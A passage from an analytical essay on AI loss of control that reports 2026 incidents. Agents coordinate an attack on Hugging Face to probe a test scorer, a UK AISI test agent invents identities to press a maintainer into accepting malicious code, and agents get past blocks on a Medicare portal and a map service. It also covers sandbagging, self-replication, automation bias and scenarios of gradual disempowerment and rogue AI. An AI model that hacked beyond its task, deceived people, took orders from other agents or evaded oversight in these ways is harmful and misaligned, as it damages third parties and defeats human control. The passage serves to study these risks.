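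The other customer lost a place because of an act that no person chose. The man had only wanted a booking, and the agent's developers had presumably never heard of the gym. Punishing the agent would achieve nothing, and it has no money to pay compensation.

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. It seems fair to hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control, but the makers of a machine that learns may be unable to predict what it will do. The gap appears to widen as an agent works out more for itself. Mitchell and colleagues note that the same question arises with autonomous weapons, where the stakes are much higher.

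When an AI agent causes harm, it is easier to justify making someone pay compensation than to justify blaming them. The law already makes some people pay for damage they did not choose, as when an employer pays for an employee's careless driving at work. A court could treat the agent's developer or user similarly, without deciding that either had behaved badly. Someone would still have to decide which of them should pay.

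People may also deserve blame for an earlier decision, such as giving an agent unmonitored access to the internet. Whether they do depends on what they could have expected at the time. Each recorded incident therefore makes it harder for later developers to claim that nobody could have foreseen similar harm.

### The recorded cases

In each of the four best-documented cases, people gave AI agents an ordinary task or a test, and the agents took steps that nobody had requested.

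| Case in 2026 | Assigned goal | What nobody asked for | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | Research public spending on medicines | Getting past blocks and opening non-public files | An Australian government agency |
| Hugging Face, July | Solve cybersecurity puzzles | A joint attack on another company's servers | Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal, and OpenAI |
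| UK AI Security Institute, July | Solve a cybersecurity challenge | Deceiving real people and trying to plant malicious code | Volunteers and users on the software site GitHub |
| Amap, September and October | Find everyday facts, such as a zoo's most-used entrance | Repeated attempts to get round a map service's defences | Alibaba, and perhaps a company whose account paid for some requests |

According to Anadolu, Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the Hugging Face attack and disclosed that Claude models had escaped their testing environments three times. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a test. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages about their tasks, and made some edits under names resembling an administrator's.

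This list can't show how often agents behave in these ways. Most of the cases come from tests, where people may keep records that an ordinary user would not. The tests also often involved hard tasks and weakened safeguards.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of puzzles in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

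After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, confirms that no human directed the individual steps.

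Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Many of the agents had puzzles that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they had soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving them. But they expected the scorer to read their records and reject any flag obtained this way. Early accounts had described the attack as a search for the answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets.

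OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. The attack harmed another company without improving the agents' scores.

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed a great deal to the incident. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that the test's 898 puzzles included 198 that none of its models had ever solved correctly. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the puzzles that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI lists the agents' persistence on such tasks as one of four causes, alongside reward hacking, unauthorised communication and agents adopting goals from one another.

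The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also got into a Modal customer's application and OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

### Whether the agents had goals of their own

Wijk and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new participants. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

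| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain infrastructure or credentials for the group | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or agents had divided it up | 25 |
| To reset the program they were meant to break into | 25 |
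| To help other agents | 21 |

The two most common reasons served the assigned task, or at least a high score on it. Helping other agents is the best candidate for a goal that served neither. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances because the results might help the others. OpenAI quotes one agent that acknowledged in its reasoning that the agents had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

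No person had asked these agents to help each other, so helping was a self-set goal. It is much less clear that it was a final goal. OpenAI trains agents to collaborate on some tasks and believes the habit carried over to tasks where it did not want collaboration. Some of the agents that helped had concluded that their own attempt had failed, so they had little to lose by helping. Others may have treated another agent's request as an instruction.

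People could easily overlook this last way of acquiring goals. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because its task did not authorise it to harm Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a deadline of six minutes. If the hospital agent accepted orders from a supplier's agent in this way, the managers could search its original instructions without finding the source of a bad purchase.

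Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulation. The agents very rarely considered alerting a human.

These findings are less certain than the table suggests, and the reasons for the attack are much less well established than its scale. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. It made errors, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no time to check its list of motives in detail. An agent's written reasoning may also not fully show what caused its behaviour.

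OpenAI and Hugging Face could shut the agents out once they knew what was happening, so the incident does not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control. But OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, after most of the leading agents had stopped running on 12 July, apparently for unrelated reasons. As the United Nations panel cautions, stopping this activity does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents.

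### Deception in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
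| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, but the runs were not independent, and a repeat of the test could produce a very different rate. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind.

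In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people's vigilance.

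AISI concludes that the agents did all this to complete the assigned challenge. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, so the deception was an instrumental goal that came from the system itself. But nobody had forbidden it either, and AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution.

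The bad prompt only partly explains the behaviour, because agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had everything they needed. A more serious uncertainty is whether the agent understood that the people were real. The maintainer would have faced the same malicious code either way, but if the agent took the people for characters in an exercise, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how willing it would be to deceive someone it knew was real. AISI's findings on this were mixed, and its analysis was still under way when it published the report.

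### A statistics portal and a zoo entrance

The July attacks arose from tests in which the agents' task was to hack. The other two cases are more worrying in one respect, because the assigned tasks were unrelated to hacking.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching Australia's public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. When a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got round the restrictions. It opened non-public files and apparently wrote files to an internal server.

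The direct harm was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor. An agent that keeps trying after a statistics portal denies it access might do more damage at a hospital or a bank.

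Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained mainly about OpenAI, which discovered the breach on 11 August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

Swarmchasers, a group of independent researchers, uncovered the zoo case when they noticed agents on Tencent's cloud service repeatedly trying to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service, between 28 September and 8 October. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that the group recorded 2,818 attempts, most of which failed. Tencent said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models and that it found no evidence of deliberate targeting or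 coordination.

A typical task was to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (2026) reports that some requests succeeded with another company's access key, and the researchers could not tell whose account paid for them. The cost was probably trivial, but the company had nothing to do with the test.

Swarmchasers also exchanged messages with the agents while they were running. According to a columnist in Mint, when asked about their motives, the agents replied that they were trying to answer users' questions as accurately as possible. That fits their behaviour, though a language model's account of its own motives is weak evidence. Nothing in the reports on either case suggests a goal beyond the assigned question.

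### What the cases add to the theory

The incidents show that agents can take harmful steps that no person directed, but not that any agent pursued a final goal of its own. In nearly every case, the harmful steps helped the agent complete an assigned task or score well on one, and the training failures behind reward hacking are enough to explain much of the behaviour. The main exception is the help that agents gave each other during the Hugging Face attack, but there are several simpler explanations for it than a final goal of their own.

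The cases also offer some support for instrumental convergence. Agents with tasks as different as a security puzzle, a question about medicines and a question about a zoo all tried to gain access to other people's systems. However, the information they were looking for was usually behind a barrier, so getting past it was the obvious next step. Stronger evidence would be an agent that gathered access long before it had any use for it, and only the Hugging Face agents came close to doing this.

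As for the responsibility gap, no person chose the individual acts, but people made identifiable decisions that allowed them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

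Responsibility is harder to divide when several organisations are involved. In the zoo case, Tencent ran the evaluation, other companies had made the models, and whoever wrote the questions had asked for data that Amap did not want bots to collect. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew where it came from. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as saying he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent would matter in a criminal case, but a company can owe compensation for damage it did not intend.

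### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Many news reports, including Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, described these incidents as AI "going rogue". The phrase can mean that an agent exceeded its task, that it turned against the people running it or that it had purposes of its own. The cases provide good evidence that agents exceeded their tasks, but little evidence that they had purposes of their own.

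Swarmchasers call an agent "rogue" if it acts outside its intended scope or completes a task in an unintended way. That definition is broad enough to include the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners. Rowan Howard-Jones, a researcher in the group, gave the Mint columnist a clearer example. If she asks an agent to check her bank balance and forgets to give it her login details, it should not hack into the bank.

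John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that people should not treat every such incident as evidence of rogue AI. He thinks the agents are pursuing the objectives they were given in ways their operators did not intend, which he considers far from science-fiction machines that humans can no longer control. He also suspects the companies of exaggerating, because frightening stories make their products sound powerful and OpenAI could benefit from regulation that puts the largest companies at the centre of oversight.

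Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators also wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt. That may explain some of the companies' language, but it doesn't explain the incidents well. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and it reported its own mistakes. Outsiders uncovered the zoo case. A company seeking publicity would probably not have kept quiet, but OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia about the Medicare breach, and Techdirt reports that it apparently knew about the takeover of the German wiki for many months without disclosing it.

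The security expert Bruce Schneier is more worried than Thickstun, largely because similar behaviour has now appeared in so many places. He compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted, and imagines an agent that hacks an airline's database to get its user onto a full flight. The two men agree on most of the facts, and both think the agents were pursuing objectives that people had assigned. They disagree about how reassuring this is. Schneier has the better argument, because a passenger who lost a seat would be just as badly off even if the agent had no purposes of its own.

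Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra's blog, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, an expression OpenAI also used. Calling it a warning depends partly on a prediction about what more capable agents will do, which the attack alone can't confirm.

Glyn Moody, writing in Techdirt, objects to the word "rogue" because it describes software as if it were human, which he says attracts readers but obscures important issues. He does not dismiss the incidents, and his article also reports researchers' growing calls to slow AI development. The Mint columnist similarly argues that attributing human motives to AI shifts blame away from the people who build and deploy it.

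Willison (2026) describes the organisation as the attacker when he writes that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies". This shows who ran the test, but readers may not realise that software chose the targets and methods. A fuller description would mention both the organisation and what the software did, for example that an agent OpenAI was testing broke into a government website while researching medicine spending. Readers would then know who should explain the incident and what behaviour they need to account for.

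## Harms to society when decisions pass to machines

In the recorded incidents, agents did things that nobody had asked for, and people could shut them out once they noticed. In a passive loss of control, people may never notice a problem, because every agent may do its job well and every decision to give it more responsibility may look sensible to the person making it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the product of many systems together.

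### From one hospital to a supply network

Suppose the hospital agent works well and forty hospitals in the region install agents like it, as do their suppliers. A human buyer might take twenty minutes to compare three offers, while an agent can compare two hundred in seconds.

The suppliers' agents then start offering a 3 per cent discount to buyers who confirm at once. A hospital that spends £40 million a year on medicines would miss out on £1.2 million in discounts if it waited for a pharmacist to consider each order. Managers who would rather delegate less would still have to explain that loss to their board.

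The pharmacist's approval may remain only as a formality. If the agent places 1,200 orders in an eight-hour shift, the pharmacist has 24 seconds to review each one. The pharmacist can spot an extra zero in that time, but can't consider whether the whole region now depends on one factory.

Experienced buyers retire and nobody trains to replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls part of this process "anticipatory disinvestment". People stop learning a skill when they expect machines to take it over, even if the machines aren't good enough yet. Colleges close their purchasing courses, and wholesalers close the phone lines that human buyers used.

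Returning to human buyers would now be expensive. If each hospital needed eight, the region would have to find 320 people with a skill that nobody teaches. A hospital that switched back alone would pay more than its neighbours and might find few suppliers willing to deal at human speed.

The network can also fail in a way that a single agent cannot. If one agent ordered extra stock after a late delivery, the others could treat the order as a sign of a shortage and empty every warehouse within minutes. Financial markets had a similar accident in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, use it as an example of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. People reversed the damage afterwards. Hospitals that still had human buyers could probably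 recover from panic ordering too, though some patients might have missed doses by then.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Much depends on whether the pharmacist, with only 24 seconds, properly checks the machine's recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such recommendations without proper checking, and researchers have measured it in doctors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three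 of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases where they appeared by about 28 points.

Both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals which suggests that they might have, because wrong advice lowered accuracy below its baseline. The review also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check, which is a concern for anyone overseeing a network of forty hospitals.

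Experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but only partly. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a rating supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
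|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No real product was involved, and few hospitals would accept one that was wrong 12 times in 40. A more reliable product would mislead people less often, but it might also make them less watchful.

Automation bias can be reduced. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, some saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations along with its general accuracy score and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. However, the ratings came from three other language models, so this approach could make a clinic safer without making it less dependent on machines.

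The effect may also be weaker in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real consultations. Researchers found no detectable sign that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. This result does not show how well physicians caught mistakes, but it counts against assuming that they simply adopt whatever a chatbot gives them.

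These studies all cover short encounters between individual doctors and a system. Gradual loss of skill is harder to measure, and the people affected may not expect it. Most participants in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small interview study, did not fear losing their clinical autonomy.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. People steer economies, cultures and states deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because these systems cannot work without them. Drug companies make medicines that patients want because patients have wages to spend. Governments pay for schools partly because they need skilled taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who obey.

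Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this second kind of influence because they have never seen a society without it. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of the economy and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI systems did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers need. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might come to resemble one that is funded by oil revenue and can neglect its citizens.

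The comparison with oil states supports a tendency, not a rule. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remains one, so institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect growing strain on such institutions, but no way to estimate how long they would last.

Some obvious remedies could make people more dependent. If the state distributed the wealth AI produced, citizens would have an income but would rely on a government that no longer needed them. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but have little say in what the economy is for, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Measured economic growth could be very high in both cases.

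### Other accounts of the handover

Critch and Russell sort society-wide risks by who is accountable for them. Their six types include harm that nobody in particular caused, products that turn out worse than their makers expected, and deliberate attacks by criminals or states. The gradual handover of decisions to machines belongs to the first of these. Critch and Russell illustrate it with a story about a "production web", in which companies automate to keep up with rivals and then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those respond faster. Eventually in the story, mining, construction, power and freight companies can supply one another without human workers or customers. Farmland and drinking water run short before people agree on when to stop the companies.

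The production web scenario includes the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe and adds a physical cause of catastrophe. It also requires robots that can do almost any job, so it is much more remote than a hospital network run by software.

Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, argues that today's language models have no final goals of their own, only those their users give them. But the companies that control the models protect them from attack, obtain money and computing power for them, and make them more capable. These are most of the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom list, except that people pursue them for business reasons. Estep expects AI systems to take over this work and eventually to acquire the dispositions behind it.

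There is substantial evidence for the first part. Estep cites Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work, so the figure is not evidence that Claude decides what to build. The claim that the dispositions will follow is conjecture. Estep's remedy is to pursue a merger between people and AI, and perhaps to combine the major systems into one. This is hard to reconcile with the diagnosis, because if the combined system went wrong, there might be nobody outside it strong enough to correct it.

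Chin and colleagues focus on what people can no longer do rather than on what AI can do. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to change goals, a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with disruptions, and smaller goals that serve the larger ones. The hospitals could fail to meet several of these requirements at once. They might see stock only through the agents, and if the wholesalers' phone lines closed, the hospitals would have no other way to act.

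Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence may be unable to decide cases, even though no machine is running the courts. The definition's drawback is that it also covers many ordinary failures, such as a tourist missing a flight. It is useful for identifying what has failed, but someone still has to judge how much the failure matters.

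### What people stand to lose

A patient might notice the change in the hospital network before the managers do. If the agents replace her usual tablets with a cheaper equivalent that makes her ill, and the pharmacist can neither explain the substitution nor override it, she has lost some control over her own treatment. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar losses of control if laws and public services become too complicated for people to handle without help.

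Her complaint may also fail, because the hospital followed its agent, the agent responded to the wholesaler's prices, and each company can show that its system worked as intended. The responsibility gap then covers a whole policy, not just a single act. Chin and colleagues mention AI systems in the Netherlands that wrongly flagged benefits applicants as fraudulent. People in that position need an official who can examine the decision and reverse it.

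Power could become more concentrated too. A company that supplied the agents for all forty hospitals could quietly favour certain drug makers. Governments could gain far more power. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that automated forces would weaken this check. Some power might also pass from people to AI systems, because the systems would make too many decisions too quickly for anyone to supervise.

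Dependence makes the other losses harder to undo. Critch and Russell compare it to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. If a region cannot buy medicine without its AI agents, it cannot refuse when the agents' supplier doubles the price. If the supplier is foreign, the dependence is also political.

### Whether the goals have to be self-set

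A hospital can passively lose control to AI systems that set no goals of their own. Kulveit and colleagues say the same can happen to whole societies, which could drift away from human interests even while each system follows its instructions. Making each system follow its instructions more faithfully would therefore not solve the problem, and might speed it up by giving managers more reason to delegate.

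Self-set goals would still make things worse. Managers who have forgotten how to buy medicines can still tell the agents to value reliability above price. If the agents chose their own aims, the managers would lose even that control. Goals that agents form as steps in a task could have a similar, smaller effect. If each agent learned to prefer partners that reply within a second, the network would exclude the last supplier with human staff, although no manager had decided that it should.

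### Whether slow adoption leaves time to respond

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this will happen. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and say this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject the idea that AI determines its own future, and they expect its spread to be slow and uncertain, like that of earlier technologies.

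Their argument separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with law firms: a new language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many firms adopt the tool. Most recent progress in generative AI has been invention. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to take decades. Hospitals would then have time to notice that their buyers were disappearing and to train more.

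Radiology supports this view. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet employs 55 per cent more radiologists than when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said that people should stop training them. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction behind that advice. Anthropic's experience is evidence against the view, since people there went from mostly writing code themselves to mostly supervising AI that writes it in about fifteen months. But Anthropic makes the AI tool, did the counting itself and works in a field where programs can test much of the output. Hospitals are likely to adopt AI more slowly.

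Neither figure measures who really decides. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment still had the final say when they accepted wrong ratings, so a hospital could employ more radiologists and still rely less on their judgement. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on speed, because a hospital saves money by cutting its purchasing staff whether neighbouring hospitals do so this year or in twenty years.

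Speed affects whether people can organise a response. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes matters worse but omitting the conflict and opposition that could slow or reverse the process. For example, a few deaths from substituted tablets might lead to a law requiring human buyers. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken it. The history of tobacco regulation partly supports both views, since the industry delayed restrictions for decades but then lost many of the fights.

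Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about the pace of change in hospitals are therefore better supported than their claims about its outcome. Measuring control directly would provide better evidence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. The hospitals could run cheaper tests by planting wrong orders to see how many the pharmacist rejects, and by having staff buy medicines without the agents for one week a year. If that week went badly, the hospitals would find out while staff could still learn from experienced buyers.

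## Catastrophic harm from systems that resist control

A system that resisted human control would be a different kind of problem from the agents in the hospital network, which never resisted anyone, because it could respond to each attempt to correct it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to escape the people cleaning it up. No AI system has caused a catastrophe by resisting control. The case for expecting one rests mainly on argument and laboratory tests, with some support from the incidents of 2026.

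### Five conditions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for active loss of control. AI systems need capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives them the chance. It helps to distinguish two more conditions: the harmful goal behind the behaviour and the failure of people's attempts to correct it.

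| Condition | What it would mean for the hospital agent | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal | It values full shelves above everything else | Better training, or tests that reveal the goal |
| Capability | It can plan for months, mislead auditors and run copies of itself elsewhere | Limits on what the system can do |
| Disposition | It deceives people rather than accept correction | Training it to accept correction |
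| Opportunity | It controls bank accounts and outside computers | Restricted access and permissions |
| Failed correction | The managers, the bank and the hosting company all fail to stop it | Monitoring, and shutdown methods that people have practised |

A catastrophe of this kind needs all five conditions, so in principle people can prevent it by removing any one. But the safeguards are not independent, because an agent that could deceive its testers might simultaneously hide its goal, its abilities and its willingness to resist.

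*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) outlines how a capable system might resist control. It could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and form alliances with people or other AI systems. To avoid being stopped, it might copy itself across many computers, as computer worms already do. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a system would not need to plot for influence that people had already handed over, so passive loss of control could create an opportunity for active loss of control.

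In February 2026, the Safety Report found early signs of the necessary capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In one laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to new servers. But the models researchers tested could not reliably complete other steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers. Some models also did worse on capability tests after learning that a high score would restrict their use, which makes such tests harder to trust.

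Part of this assessment is now out of date. The Safety Report described evasion and deception as rudimentary behaviours that researchers saw in particular laboratory settings. Agents have since shown such behaviour on the live internet, in the Hugging Face attack and in AISI's test. People could still stop these agents, so human correction had not failed.

Opportunity depends on how people deploy a system. The Safety Report distinguishes the importance of what the system works with, the channels it can act through, and the actions it has permission to take. An agent that can rent computers has a chance to replicate itself, which a customer-service chatbot lacks. Restricting access is therefore one of the more practical precautions, but it also makes an agent less useful, and competition may push companies to loosen the restrictions.

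### Whether people could correct the problem

Carlsmith does not think power-seeking systems would necessarily succeed. He expects early failures to serve as warnings that prompt companies to recall products and governments to pass laws or sign treaties. Nuclear accidents are part of why some countries built fewer nuclear power stations, and societies have largely avoided human cloning even though a forecast based only on commercial incentives might have predicted otherwise.

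This process could fail for several reasons. If AI systems increasingly automate the development of better ones, people may have little time to learn from each failure. If safe systems cost more or work less well, careful developers will fall behind careless ones. A system with long-term goals might behave well for years because open resistance was not yet worth the risk. A clear warning helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI did not always act on clear warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

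### How a rogue AI might arise

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". A system can meet this definition without having harmed anyone. The definition is much narrower than Swarmchasers'.

Bengio starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle learn as well as a person. It would then surpass people, because it could copy itself and pool what the copies learned. He concludes that a superintelligent system with goals could go rogue unless those goals reliably protected human wellbeing. He acknowledges that this shows only that someone could build a rogue AI, and describes several ways this might happen.

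The quickest route to a rogue AI is for someone to create one deliberately. A person who wants to kill a great many people could build a rogue AI or give a capable system that goal. Such people are rare and today usually lack the means, but Bengio fears that widely available AI would change that. In this case a person sets the final goal, but the system might still form harmful goals of its own while pursuing it, and its creator might be no more able to stop it than anyone else.

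A second possibility is that people give a system a reasonable goal and it pursues that goal by harmful means. This follows from the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. Bengio imagines asking an AI system to fix climate change without making clear what counts as harm. The system could identify people as the main obstacle.

Wireheading is more unusual. The name comes from experiments in which animals could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains, and kept pressing it instead of eating or drinking. An AI system might similarly find a way to give itself reward, and could then value keeping that reward above anything people had asked it to do. A powerful system might treat people as a threat to that reward. Reward hacking is common, but researchers have not seen a system go this far. The Hugging Face agents' interest in their scorer came closest.

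Bengio also worries about researchers who want to build human-like machines with emotions and a survival instinct. LeCun's reassurance that AI systems never evolved such an instinct would not apply if designers built one in. Finally, competition could favour dangerous systems even if nobody wants that. Developers constantly try small variations and copy whatever works best. If autonomous or manipulative systems perform better, they will spread, much as successful organisms do.

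A rogue AI could arise by these routes, but they don't show how likely that is. Bengio wrote the essay, co-wrote the *Science* paper and chaired the Safety Report, so agreement among the three should count for less than agreement among three independent sources.

### The expected outcomes

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* warns of large-scale loss of life, destruction of the biosphere, and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Marginalisation, which Carlsmith calls disempowerment, means that people survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their future. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, suggests that an AI system merely indifferent to human survival could wipe people out by altering the Earth's environment for its own purposes.

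An irreversible loss of control over some AI systems would not necessarily be catastrophic, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). For example, a program might survive on forgotten servers for decades and do no harm beyond wasting electricity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* is more pessimistic about cases where people could never regain control. It says their severity would vary, but most would probably leave humanity permanently worse off than it could have been.

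McLean, Read and colleagues (2023), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, reviewed the peer-reviewed literature on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. They found 16 suitable articles and sorted the risks into six categories:

- AGI removing itself from the control of its owners or managers
- AGI being given or developing unsafe goals
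- the development of unsafe AGI
- AGI with poor ethics, morals and values
- inadequate management of AGI
- existential risks

The categories overlap. An AGI could fall into four of them if poor management led it to develop an unsafe goal, escape its owners' control and then threaten humanity's existence. The category on goals also includes both goals that people give the system and goals that it develops itself, although the two call for different precautions. The 16 articles were philosophical discussions, modelling exercises and assessments of existing safety procedures, so the review can show what scholars feared but not how often such harms occur.

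### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith, who wrote his report while working for the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the risk. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. His argument has six premises, and he gives each one a probability, assuming that all the earlier premises are true.

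| Premise: by 2070 ... | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
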